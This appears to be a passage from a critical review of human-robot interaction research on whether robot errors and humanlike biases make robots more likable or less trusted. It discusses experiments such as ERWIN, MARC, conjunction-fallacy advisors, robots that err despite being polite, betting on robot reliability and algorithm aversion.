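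Much of this work draws on the "like me" hypothesis, which holds that people favour what resembles them. It overlaps with the pratfall effect, in which a blunder makes someone more appealing only if they seemed superior beforehand. Under the "like me" hypothesis, a humanlike mistake should make any robot more appealing, however able it is, and should do so more than a malfunction would.

### Turning a bias into behaviour

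*The Effects of Cognitive Biases and Imperfectness in Long-term Robot-Human Interactions* describes four experiments on robots with humanlike flaws, which Biswas and Murray, roboticists at the University of Lincoln, ran over three years. A cognitive bias is a systematic error in how people judge or remember things. The researchers chose biases that are common, are easy for other people to notice and do little harm to everyday relationships.

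Their first robot, ERWIN, is a head on a metal base, about 40 centimetres tall, with a jaw and eyebrows that form five expressions. They had it show misattribution, which is remembering something but attributing it to the wrong source. ERWIN needed earlier information to misremember, so each of the 30 participants met it three times, at least a week apart. At the first meeting it asked for the person's name, hobbies and favourite food, and made no errors. It recalled these details correctly at one of the next two meetings and got them wrong at the other. Half the participants saw the errors at the second meeting and half at the third, so that growing familiarity with the robot wouldn't favour either version. A hidden person controlled ERWIN throughout and watched through the cameras in its eyes.

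Biswas and Murray divided the bias into three parts and wrote lines for each. ERWIN showed forgetfulness by greeting people by the wrong name, such as Dave. It showed false memory by telling them they had given that name last time, and source confusion by saying it must have met someone else who looked like them. The accurate version used the right name, said it had remembered correctly and changed the subject.

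After each meeting, people answered questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Their total scores averaged 87.9 for the forgetful robot and 47.7 for the accurate one. If the totals cover the 11 questions whose reliability Biswas and Murray report, the averages per question were about 8.0 and 4.3.

The difference is about three standard deviations, or five times the likability effect in Salzburg, and it is hard to believe that getting someone's name wrong could produce such a large effect by itself. The accurate robot's score is also strangely low, since few people would mark a robot down for remembering their name. Comparison with the forgetful robot can explain only part of this low score, because half the participants rated the accurate robot before meeting the forgetful one.

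One likely reason for the gap is that the questionnaire partly measured amusement. It asked people how many times ERWIN had made them chuckle, and how good that was. A robot that mistakenly calls someone Dave and then blames a lookalike will score well on that question because the mistake is funny, whether or not it makes the robot seem human.

The sample size is also unclear. Biswas and Murray report 30 participants, but when describing how well people recognised ERWIN's expressions, they equate 57% of participants with 8 to 10 people and 21% with 2 or 3. Those figures fit a group of about 14.

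### A robot that couldn't talk

The second experiment used MyKeepon, a small dancing toy that communicates through movements and noises. The bias was the empathy gap, people's difficulty understanding a feeling they don't currently share, as when someone angry can't imagine being happy.

People clapped, and the unbiased MyKeepon jumped the same number of times. The biased one often miscounted. It became overjoyed when it got the number right and too sad when it got it wrong, and it sometimes stopped responding. Miscounting claps has little to do with empathy, so this experiment tested a robot that was moody and bad at counting.

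Biswas and Murray analysed ratings from 28 people who met both versions of the robot. Total scores over 14 questions averaged 55.4 for the biased robot and 52.4 for the unbiased one. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) because almost everyone's score shifted in the same direction, but it is only about 0.2 points per question on a ten-point scale. Some of it may reflect familiarity, since Biswas and Murray write in one place that the biased session came second, though in another they describe the order as random.

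The biased version's advantage was about 3.7 points per question with ERWIN, but 0.2 with a robot that could not joke or make excuses. This suggests that most of ERWIN's advantage may have come from what it said about its mistakes, although the robots and their faults also differed in other ways.

### MARC's conversations

The other two experiments used MARC, a 3D-printed humanoid. In the first, four versions of MARC held conversations of eight to ten minutes. One was unbiased, and the others showed misattribution, the empathy gap or the Dunning-Kruger effect, which is the tendency of unskilled people to overestimate their ability. The Dunning-Kruger version asked people about their favourite music, told them it was no good and recommended something else. If they argued, it told them they were wrong, but eventually conceded that it might be wrong.

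Thirty people met all four versions. Another 40 met only one each, ten to a version, on three occasions at least a week apart. These 40 gave the following average ratings, on seven-point scales:

| | Unbiased | Misattribution | Empathy gap | Dunning-Kruger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort | 3.41 | 5.42 | 5.23 | 5.58 |
| Liking for the experience | 4.10 | 5.17 | 5.12 | 5.14 |
| Rapport with the robot | 3.75 | 5.34 | 4.57 | 5.00 |

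Every biased version did better than the unbiased one on every measure, and the 30 people who met all four versions also preferred the biased ones. People felt most comfortable with a robot that insulted their taste in music.

However, the biased robots also talked more. The unbiased MARC would ask whether someone liked football, listen to the answer, say "Okay" or "That is great" and move to the next topic. The biased versions offered an opinion, waited for a reply and could continue the topic if the person did. Biswas and Murray kept the unbiased dialogue brief so that nothing in it could reflect a bias. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant people were comparing biased robots that held a conversation with an unbiased one that barely did.

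The biased robot was sometimes also warmer than the unbiased one. The unbiased version said "Hello" and asked for the person's name. The empathy-gap version, in its cheerful state, called the person "my friend", admired the beautiful day and hoped they were feeling great. Most people would prefer the warmer greeting even if neither robot had any faults.

The differences between the biased versions also suggest that talkativeness mattered. The empathy-gap robot was cheerful in some conversations and glum, brief and unwilling to talk in others. Among the 30 people who met every version, its total score was about 5 points higher than the unbiased robot's, while the other two biased versions scored about 10 points higher. Biswas and Murray note in *Can Cognitive biases in Robots make more 'Likeable' Human-Robot Interactions*, a separate account of the MARC experiments, that some participants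 disliked the empathy-gap robot's less responsive behaviour. The unbiased MARC never argued with anyone, but one person who had met a more argumentative version said "It was incredible to argue with a robot".

### Excuses and jokes

In the last experiment, 45 people played rock-paper-scissors with MARC at three meetings, with 15 people assigned to each version of the robot. The unbiased version announced who had won. A second version had a self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on something else. When it won, it bragged and gave the person tips. When it lost, it claimed it hadn't been ready or had something in its eye, and sometimes accused the person of cheating.

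People rated the self-serving robot higher on all four measures, by 1.38 points for comfort, 0.97 for rapport, 0.77 for liking and 0.41 for pleasure. On the individual pleasure questions, however, those who played the unbiased robot found the experience more pleasing and satisfying, while those who played the self-serving one found it more enjoyable and entertaining. Some at first believed the self-serving robot's excuses and thought they really had played too fast, but they found the excuses funny once it kept making them.

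In the third version, which had what Biswas and Murray call the humour effect, MARC joked about winning and losing, and told funny stories to encourage people who were losing. In psychology, the humour effect is the tendency to remember funny things better than ordinary ones, but they didn't give MARC this tendency. This version also scored above the unbiased one, even though its jokes and stories weren't mistakes, which makes it difficult to credit the errors for the success of the other versions.

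The ratings over time are more useful. At the first meeting, the self-serving and unbiased robots had similar total scores, 23.3 and 21.8. By the end, the self-serving robot's score had fallen by 3.0 points and the unbiased robot's by 7.0. People described the unbiased MARC as "very mechanical" and said that the game became less enjoyable after a few rounds. Biswas and Murray conclude that humanlike imperfection can sustain long-term companionship. But people may just tire more slowly of a robot with more to say, and three meetings of about ten minutes are limited evidence about long-term companionship.

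The experiments should also have compared the biased robot with one that talked and joked as much but got people's names right. Without that comparison, they show that people enjoy a robot with some personality, but not whether its mistakes added to their enjoyment.

### The conjunction fallacy

*Social robot advisors* (Polakow, Laban and colleagues, 2022) largely avoided this problem by having two robots give the same kind of advice in the same form, with only one making a common human reasoning error.

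The error was the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrated in 1983 with a fictional woman called Linda. She is bright and outspoken, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Many people think it more likely that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If 10 out of 200 women like Linda work as bank tellers, then at most 10 of the 200 can be feminist bank tellers. In general, the probability that two things are both true can't exceed the probability of either one:

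P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

According to Polakow and colleagues, 85% of people made the error in the original study, and about half or more did in later ones. The rate depends heavily on the circumstances. In one experiment without a reward for the right answer, 58% of people working alone made the error, compared with 26% of people working in threes. The rate fell below 20% when researchers asked how many of 200 women like Linda fit each description.

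Polakow and colleagues placed two NAO robots, one red and one blue, on either side of a laptop. Fifty people in Israel worked through two stories with them. In one, participants judged which suspects had robbed a diamond shop. In the other, they judged which pieces had sold for the most at an art auction. The robots took turns stating probabilities, and participants chose which robot they agreed with, twice in each story.

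In the robbery example, the fallacious robot gave a 90% chance that suspect C was guilty, 50% that suspect D was, and 70% that both were. It therefore rated D's guilt as less likely than C and D both being guilty. The logical robot gave 90% for C, 70% for D and 50% for both.

The supposedly logical robot's figures are also inconsistent. The chance that at least one of two suspects is guilty is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both are, which here comes to 90 + 70 − 50 = 110%. In this example at least, people were choosing between a common human fallacy and a less familiar one.

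### Agreement, liking and jobs

People agreed with the fallacious robot in 61% of their choices about art and 54% of their choices about the robbery. Polakow and colleagues had predicted something like this, reasoning that judging art is more emotional and solving a crime more analytical. Only the art result differed significantly from an even split, and it was borderline (p = 0.047) in the analysis that accounted for each person making two choices.

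The difference between the two stories, 61% versus 54%, could easily be chance, even though one result was significant and the other wasn't. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p value of about 0.3. The data fit a slight preference for the fallacious robot in both stories about as well as they fit a preference that depends on context. Across both stories, people chose the fallacious robot 57.5% of the time.

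That preference may come from agreement with the robot's answers rather than from its resemblance to people. When participants rated probabilities themselves, 66% to 82% committed the fallacy, depending on the question. Someone who believes a wrong answer will agree with a robot that gives a similar one, just as they would with a textbook that made the same error. To show that people favour a robot because it is like them, an experiment would have to find that they like the robot more, or trust it on other subjects.

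After the two stories, people rated the robots on all five Godspeed scales, including likability, and their ratings didn't differ significantly on any of them. Polakow and colleagues had 50 participants, close to the 52 they had calculated they needed to detect a likability difference as large as the one in Salzburg. When asked which robot they would take home, people split 48% to 52%. Some gave the robot's colour as their reason, including one who said "blue is calmer".

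Participants also chose one of the robots for each of six jobs: barman, psychologist, caregiver, analyst, jury member and investment banker. Polakow and colleagues expected the fallacious robot to get the more emotional jobs and the logical robot the more analytical ones, but participants showed no significant preference for either robot in any job. In an exploratory analysis, more agreeable people gave more jobs to the fallacious robot and more neurotic people gave more to the logical one. This result needs to be tested in a new sample before anyone relies on it.

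Participants couldn't consciously tell the robots apart, so the likability result can't show that noticeable mistakes make a robot seem humble or approachable. The experiment is better evidence about how people respond to a robot's advice. People's later probability estimates correlated with those of the robot they had agreed with (0.57 for the robbery and 0.45 for art) but not with those of the other robot. The robots may have influenced them, or people may have picked the robot that already matched their own view.

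An earlier online study by the same group had a different result. Participants watched videos of two robots answering questions, one logically and one with the fallacy, and chose the logical robot significantly more often. Polakow, Teodorescu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Judgmental Fallacies with Social Robot Advisors*, report that participants nevertheless found the fallacious robot more likeable and more intelligent, but gave the logical robot jobs that call for trust, such as jury member and analyst.

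This is the best evidence in either study that a reasoning error can make a robot more likable, though people also trusted that robot less. But neither the likability difference nor the difference in jobs appeared in the later experiment with physical robots. Oddly, people also rated the fallacious robot as more intelligent while mostly choosing the other robot's answers.

The format may explain why the logical robot did better online. Online participants chose between complete rankings, which Polakow and colleagues found reduced fallacies by itself. In the laboratory, the robots spoke one after the other, giving three percentages each, which probably made the error harder to spot.

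### Forgetting without a joke

*The Pratfall Effect and Interpersonal Impressions of a Robot* (2019) tested forgetting again, with less encouraging results. Some people met a robot that forgot information they had given it, some met one that forgot and apologised, and others met one that remembered. The robot that remembered made the best impression.

This is nearly the opposite of the ERWIN result, although the fault is similar. The main difference may be that ERWIN insisted on the wrong name and then invented a lookalike, which gave people something to laugh at. Ordinary forgetting is less entertaining and can suggest that the robot wasn't listening. Between friends, too, a forgotten name can be slightly insulting unless the person who forgot it makes it funny.

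It is uncertain whether forgetting someone's preferences is especially damaging. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* credits that finding to a 2015 study by Salem and colleagues, but Polakow and colleagues describe the study as a comparison between a faulty robot and one that worked. So does *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017), which appears to describe the same work at the University of Hertfordshire. If that description is right, the study is weak evidence about which kind of error is worse. According to the 2017 paper, people also found the working robot more humanlike than the faulty one, which counts against the idea that faults make robots seem more human.

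### Humanlike and machinelike errors of equal cost

To test whether it matters that a mistake is humanlike, an experiment has to compare humanlike mistakes with machinelike ones that are equally inconvenient. Otherwise, people may prefer one kind because it wastes less of their time. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison. The Salzburg robot made both kinds of error, but every participant in the error group encountered both, so the likability scores don't show the effect of each kind separately.

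The closest experiment is *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), which showed people videos of a robot picking up objects and placing them elsewhere. It borrowed three categories from research on human error. Slips are failures of execution. Mistakes, in this narrower sense, are failures of planning, such as taking the wrong object. Lapses are failures of memory or attention that lead to a missed step.

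After each video, people bet either on the robot's next attempt or on a fair coin, and would lose $2 of their payment if they bet wrong. Choosing the coin meant they thought the robot would fail more than half the time. Betting is a better measure than a questionnaire because the money gave people a reason to answer honestly.

Wrong plans reduced the robot's perceived reliability the least, while slips and lapses both reduced it a lot. All three kinds of failure spoiled the same simple task, so their consequences were at least similar. Forgetting a step is very human, but people didn't judge the robot more leniently for it. They may reason that a robot that picks up the wrong object can be corrected, while one that drops things or loses track has a deeper fault. However, the study measured expected reliability, not liking. All three categories also come from human error, so the study didn't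 compare humanlike errors with machinelike ones.

A direct test would be fairly easy to build. One robot could wrongly call a returning visitor Dave, while another reads out a meaningless customer number instead of a name. Each would then ask for the name once and continue with the same conversation, so both errors would delay the visitor by a few seconds. A third robot would get the name right and talk just as much. Under the "like me" hypothesis, the first robot should be the most popular. If people simply enjoy surprises, the second might be equally popular.

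### How the "like me" hypothesis fares

The ERWIN and MARC ratings give the hypothesis some support, if one ignores the jokes and the extra conversation, and the online study of fallacious advice gives it a little. But resemblance doesn't seem to make people more forgiving. *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024) found that people were generally more forgiving of errors by other people than of errors by robots, which fits the hypothesis. However, they were also more forgiving of search engines than of robots, though search engines resemble people even less. Expectations may matter more than resemblance here, since people are used to search engines returning bad results.

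Humanlike body language can increase the suspicion that a robot's errors cause. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) had 50 people talk and make joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Sometimes it gave sound advice, and sometimes it interrupted people or pushed illogical suggestions, as people do in meetings. For some participants it gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and for others it stayed still. The errors made people more suspicious of the robot, especially when it was expressive. Ayaz and de Visser (2026) point out that all the participants were young men, so the result may not hold for everyone.

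Experiments with machines that make no deliberate errors have found a similar result. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes experiments in which people dealing with a humanlike agent became less cooperative over time, while those dealing with a robotic one stayed steady. Across the experiments, the humanlike agents influenced people's behavior less.

Studies of people had already given some reason to doubt the hypothesis. The average contestant in the 1966 experiment was presumably more like the students who rated him than the brilliant one was, yet spilling coffee lowered only the average contestant's ratings. Kiesler and Goldberg's observers were also harsher on blunderers who resembled them. If resemblance doesn't make people more forgiving of a person's blunders, there is little reason to expect it to make them more forgiving of a robot's.

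## Experiments and surveys in which errors made people think less of the robot

When people depend on a robot, its errors usually lower their opinion of it. Most of the experiments that found this measured trust, satisfaction or expected reliability rather than how much people liked the robot, so some are compatible with the favourable results from Salzburg and Bielefeld. But in at least one, people also enjoyed the faulty robot less.

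### Polite robots that bring the wrong thing

Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, tested whether good manners offset a robot's mistakes. They used two robots that don't look like people. Thirty engineering students worked with a small robot arm that brought them coloured cubes to stack in a set order. Another 29 watched through the camera of a wheeled robot as it drove around three rooms, and put together a three-letter Hebrew word from the one letter in each room.

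Each student used four versions of the same robot. It was either polite or strict, and it either worked correctly or made errors. The polite robot followed three rules from the linguist Robin Lakoff: don't impose, give options and be friendly. It greeted students on a screen and let them choose which cube or room came next. The strict robot told them what to do and chose the order itself, but it wasn't rude.

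After each version, students rated their enjoyment, satisfaction and trust on five-point scales. The median ratings were these:

| | Enjoyment | Satisfaction | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm, polite and correct | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Arm, strict and correct | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Arm, strict with errors | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Arm, polite with errors | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Wheeled, polite and correct | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
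| Wheeled, strict and correct | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Wheeled, strict with errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Wheeled, polite with errors | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Errors lowered the robot arm's scores on all three measures, and politeness didn't make up for them. The strict arm that worked scored significantly higher than the polite arm that erred (p < 0.0001 for each measure).

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the correct but strict robot did better than the polite but faulty one in both studies, but their figures for the wheeled robot don't support this. Its two versions had the same median satisfaction and trust, the faulty one scored half a point higher on enjoyment, and the p values ranged from 0.92 to 1.00. The wheeled robot stood out only when it was both polite and correct.

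The polite and strict robots also made different errors. When they erred, the polite arm might give a red cube to a student who had pressed the black button, while the strict arm brought the cubes in an awkward order. The polite wheeled robot went to a different room from the one the student had picked, while the strict one visited the rooms in the wrong order. Offering someone a choice and then ignoring it is arguably worse than not offering one, so the polite robots may have done badly because their errors were worse.

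The wheeled robot's ratings fit this explanation. Visiting the rooms in the wrong order did not measurably change the strict version's ratings, presumably because the three letters were easy to rearrange. Ignoring the student's choice significantly lowered the polite version's ratings on all three measures.

Kumar and colleagues suggest instead that politeness may have raised students' expectations, which made the errors more disappointing. The polite, faulty arm scored lower than the strict, faulty one on every measure, but none of the differences was significant. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) describes an experiment by Cha and colleagues that gives the idea some support. People saw a robot that spoke conversationally as more capable than one limited to functional speech, but after an error they saw the conversational robot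 as less capable.

It's less clear why errors made people think less of the arm than of the wheeled robot. Students sat next to the arm and could see exactly what it did, whereas they saw the wheeled robot's surroundings through a camera while solving a word puzzle. Kumar and colleagues also propose that errors do less harm when people can easily correct them, and give the cube task as an example. But errors did the most harm in the cube task, so this explanation doesn't work.

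### Betting on a robot after it fails

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, 326 participants bet on either a robot arm or a coin toss. The robot had to put a plastic water bottle in the bin. Participants bet before and after watching a video, and rated their confidence in each bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted this confidence as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, so someone who went from betting on the robot with a confidence of 4 to betting on the coin with a confidence of 2 had a change of −6.

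The average changes in score after a slip (bad execution), a lapse (losing track of the plan), a mistake (the wrong plan) or a success were as follows:

| What the video showed | Kind of failure | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | Slip | −3.40 |
| Reached for the bottle and froze for 15 seconds | Lapse | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | Mistake | −1.68 |
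| Put a stapler in the bin | Mistake | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | Mistake | +0.19 |
| Put the bottle in the bin | None | +1.31 |

The evidence that the kind of failure matters is weaker than it looks in the table. A test comparing the five failures gave a p value of 0.034, which rose to 0.068 after the researchers corrected for running three planned tests. Each average has a standard error of 0.8 to 0.9 points. The slip probably did more harm than the thermos mistake, since their averages differ by 3.6 points, about three times the standard error of that difference. But the slip and the lapse could easily be equally harmful, and so could the lapse and the marker mistake.

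If the differences are real, part of the reason may be that people didn't notice every mistake. In the thermos video, 42% thought the robot had succeeded, even though the bottle was still on the table, so the researchers added the stapler and marker videos. A stapler is harder to confuse with a bottle, yet putting it in the bin also did little harm to people's opinion of the robot.

A more general explanation is that people gave the robot credit for what it could do. A robot that puts a stapler in the bin has shown that it can pick something up, carry it and let go in the right place. One person who saw this wrote, "I know it is capable but not sure overall". The robot in the marker video got both the object and the destination wrong, which may be why it lost more. A robot that can't grip the bottle hasn't shown that it can do any of the task.

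The researchers suggest two other explanations. People may have been lenient about the thermos because it resembles a bottle. Some people also thought the robot with the marker was disobeying, so they may have doubted its willingness more than its ability. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it compared only three mistakes.

The effect of a failure didn't last long. When the robot failed and then succeeded in the same video, people's scores afterwards were statistically indistinguishable from the scores of those who had seen it succeed straight away. Everyone then watched two more successes, after which 95% bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. People whose first video had ended in failure still scored lower on average (3.88 against 4.58), but they had seen two successes and the others three, so the gap may not be due to the failure itself.

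This recovery is easier to explain if people were judging the robot's ability than if they had come to dislike it. The same recovery may not happen with a robot that keeps failing, and participants had only $2 at stake on each bet.

### Distrusting a robot and following it anyway

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, found that faults lowered people's trust in a home companion robot but not their cooperation with it. The robot made strange requests of visitors, asking them to throw away letters, water a plant with orange juice, and use a password to get confidential information from a laptop (Flook, Shrinah and colleagues, *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*).

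Whether people could undo what the robot asked them to do did influence their willingness to comply. For example, a visitor can take a letter back out of the bin but can't get orange juice out of a plant pot. People seem to have considered the consequences of each request, but not given much thought to whether a robot that had just malfunctioned should be making it.

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided people to a room, and then artificial smoke and a fire alarm simulated an emergency. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, only errors during the emergency itself put people off following the robot. Even then, some followed it towards a dark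 room blocked by furniture.

In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), Wagner, one of Robinette's co-authors, takes the work as evidence that people tend to overtrust robots. That may be right, but the participants may also have guessed the fire wasn't real. The researchers suggested that people might have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought they had to in order to finish the experiment. The same could be true of the visitors with the orange juice.

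Errors can reduce compliance when following the robot has an obvious downside. In a later experiment by Robinette and colleagues (2017), a robot guided people through a simulated maze under time pressure. People were less likely to follow the robot if it had been slow or had failed altogether. They could see that it was wasting their time, whereas a robot that guides people badly to a meeting room might still know where the fire exit is.

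Flook and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments with 160 people in total. In the first, the humanoid robot Pepper gave people instructions for building a toy car, and they then rated their trust in it. In the second, the researchers used a different robot and judged trust by how people positioned themselves around it. Errors reduced trust slightly. The researchers had expected people to forgive technical failures more readily than bad decisions, because technical failures seem easier to fix, but they found no significant difference between kinds of error.

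They doubt that short laboratory experiments can measure trust well. A person who calls a robot trustworthy may really be rating the researcher who programmed it. Errors would then seem less harmful than they are, because people would expect a university to have made sure that nothing very bad could happen.

### Robots that learn and children who teach or play with them

People might be more patient with a robot that is still learning, as they are with a human apprentice. Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Do We Perceive Our Trainee Robots?* First, 173 people judged how serious various errors would be in a cooking task. Another 138 then taught a robot online how they liked their food prepared.

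The robot improved during training, but an error near the end still damaged people's trust. Larger errors did more harm, and even a small one significantly reduced trust. Some people taught a tidy-looking robot and others an untidy one. People saw the tidy robot as more professional but trusted it no more than the untidy one.

The timing may explain why the robot got so little credit for its progress. A mistake in the last lesson, unlike one in the first, suggests that the learning hasn't worked. In the betting experiment the failure came first, and later successes repaired most of the damage. The two results are compatible if people give more weight to what a robot did last.

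The evidence on children is much weaker. *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 20 studies with participants aged 3 to 17. It separated social trust, such as whether a child would tell the robot a secret, from competency trust, which is whether the child thinks the robot is able and reliable. In one analysis, errors raised competency trust by 1.80 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect in favour of faulty robots.

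There is good reason to doubt this figure. It comes from three measurements, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 3.20. When Stower and colleagues analysed both kinds of trust together, the effect on competency trust fell to 0.20 and was no longer significant. Their descriptions of the two studies of errors that measured trust don't fit a large gain either. In one, a robot lost credibility when its hint in a game turned out to be wrong. The other found no consistent difference between a reliable and an unreliable robot.

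The estimates for social trust and liking were also positive but not significant. Most of the studies were too small to detect much, and a typical one had about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of average size. The meta-analysis is therefore equally poor evidence that errors help and that they do no harm.

Stower and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which Hancock and colleagues identified a robot's attributes and performance as key influences on adults' trust. One would expect this if people mainly trust robots that work.

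### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people can abandon a forecasting algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is still the best option, and called this algorithm aversion. In their experiments, participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as predictions of how well business students would do. They chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on a human, either themselves or someone else. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

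People turn against a very able machine adviser after it makes a few errors, although they tolerate larger errors from a person. This finding is almost the reverse of the pratfall effect. People may react this way because they expect a machine to be perfect and think that a person can learn from mistakes.

A later paper, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The participants hadn't seen the algorithm err, so this result doesn't conflict with the earlier one. People don't seem to dislike algorithms in general, but they can lose confidence in one quickly.

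Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by a small amount. Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Watch Me Improve*, found that experience with an imperfect adviser made people rely on it less if it was an algorithm but not if it was human. Showing that the algorithm could learn made the drop smaller. This effect fits the quick recovery in the betting experiment better than it fits the result for the trainee robot, which lost trust even though it had improved.

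Algorithm aversion may not carry over fully to social robots. People might forgive a robot's errors because they find it charming, but a forecast has no charm. Dietvorst and colleagues also gave people a human alternative, whereas participants in the Salzburg study didn't have to choose between the robot and a better interviewer. But someone deciding whether to let a robot handle their medication would have to make that kind of choice.

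### Apologies, compensation and swearing

When an error lowers people's opinion of a robot, the robot's response may partly restore that opinion. In *Gracefully mitigating breakdowns in robotic services*, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010) had 317 people read about a robot that brought someone the wrong drink. In some versions the robot apologised, offered compensation or gave the person other options, and in some it had warned of its limits beforehand. The error severely damaged ratings of the robot and the service, and all the strategies reduced the damage.

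The best way for the robot to respond to its mistake depended on what people wanted from a service. An apology worked best for those who valued a good relationship with whoever served them, while compensation worked best for those who mainly wanted the service to be useful.

Brooks, Begum and Yanco (2016) also found that recovery strategies made people's reactions to a robot's failure less negative. They used a survey about autonomous robots, so their participants, like those of Lee and colleagues, were imagining the failure, which is probably easier to forgive than a real one.

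Apologies don't always work. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Engelhardt and colleagues (2017) in which people thought better of a robot that ignored its errors than of one that politely acknowledged or explained them. An apology may draw attention to an error that people would otherwise have overlooked, or take up time they would rather spend on the task.

*Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* describes two online studies that give some idea of how much a robot's wording matters after a mistake. In them, 76 students and 98 members of the US public watched videos in which a wheeled robot with an arm bumped into a table, knocked over a cup and dropped a pen. After each accident, the robot said nothing, said something mild such as "Oops", or swore.

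Both groups rated the robot as warmer, more competent and more humanlike when it spoke than when it stayed silent. Swearing made no significant difference to these ratings, but it did make people more uncomfortable, and both groups liked the mild version best. The public liked the swearing robot no more than the silent one. Some of the discomfort came from one religious swear word, and without it the students liked both speaking robots equally.

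The researchers then had the robot hand out gift bags in a university library, bumping into the table each time. Of the 52 people who took part, 17% laughed when the robot said nothing, 71% when it said "oops" and 76% when it swore. But they rated the speaking robots no friendlier than the silent one and no better at the job. About a fifth of those who met the silent robot didn't realise it had made a mistake.

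Whether the robot spoke therefore seems to matter more than whether it swore. It's less certain that people were responding to the robot's admission of an error, since they may simply prefer a robot that talks.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments that favour faulty robots differ from the less favourable ones in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Robot | What an error cost the person | Measure | Effect of errors |
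| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salzburg | Humanoid | Short waits and repetition | Liking | Higher |
| Bielefeld | Humanoid | An item in the wrong place | Liking | Higher, not significantly |
| Kumar and colleagues, cubes | Arm | The wrong cube or an awkward order | Enjoyment, satisfaction, trust | Lower |
| Betting | Arm, on video | Up to $2 a bet | Expected reliability | Lower for slips and lapses |

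The results conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. For instance, people who played against Ragni and colleagues' faulty robot enjoyed the interaction more but rated the robot as less competent. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the arm's errors also reduced enjoyment. The median enjoyment rating fell by 1 point for the strict arm and by 2.5 points for the polite one.

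The error's connection to the task is a more promising explanation for the rest. The Salzburg robot's errors seldom stopped anyone from finishing, whereas the arm's only job was to bring cubes. *Effects of Task-Dependent Robot Errors on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* tested this idea directly by comparing robots that had previously failed at a related or an unrelated task. As expected, this 2019 pilot study found that people trusted the robot more when the earlier failure was in an unrelated task. However, the study had only nine participants and acknowledged design flaws, and it measured trust, not liking.

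*A matter of consequences* and the cooking experiment both found that errors damage trust more when the stakes are higher. Nobody appears to have tested whether higher stakes also make errors reduce liking more. Stakes probably don't explain the difference between Salzburg and the cube task, since the errors in both only wasted a little of people's time.

There is little evidence that people forgive humanoid robots more easily than other robots. Kumar and colleagues compared two kinds of non-humanoid robot but gave each a different task, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the robot's form. Ayaz and colleagues found that errors by the humanoid robot Pepper made people more suspicious, especially when its body language was more humanlike.

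Each student in the cube task used both the faulty arm and a working version, while people in Salzburg met only one version of the robot. Seeing both could make errors look worse, although the people who met both versions of ERWIN preferred the forgetful one. An experiment could test this by showing some people both versions of a robot and others only one.

Experience with robots could also matter. Kumar and colleagues' engineering students had used robots in their courses, while most participants in the Salzburg study were new to them. Few researchers have compared experienced and inexperienced participants. Of the 52 studies that Honig and Oron-Gilad reviewed, only four included both, and 30 didn't report how much experience their participants had.

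## Video and field observation of how people react to robot errors

Video shows how people react when a robot makes an error, whereas questionnaires record what they think of the robot afterward. People on video often smile or laugh at the error. This may not mean that they find it endearing, since people also laugh when they are embarrassed or frustrated, and they seem to laugh much more when they have company.

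### How researchers coded the videos

Giuliani and colleagues reviewed 201 videos of 137 people interacting with four robots. One robot served drinks at a bar, one built wooden toys with a partner, one asked pedestrians for directions, and one learned a task from people who guided its movements by hand. The researchers used only videos in which something went wrong, and these contained 578 error situations (427 social norm violations and 151 technical failures).

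Two people independently marked the errors in each video. They sometimes disagreed, partly because one thought more like an engineer and the other paid more attention to the social side. When a robot says it didn't understand, an engineer sees a failure of speech recognition, but people often say the same thing to each other. If their marks overlapped by less than 75%, they watched the video again and agreed on the errors. They decided to judge errors from the participant's point of view, so an error by the robot bartender began when the customer could see that it was going to grasp the wrong bottle.

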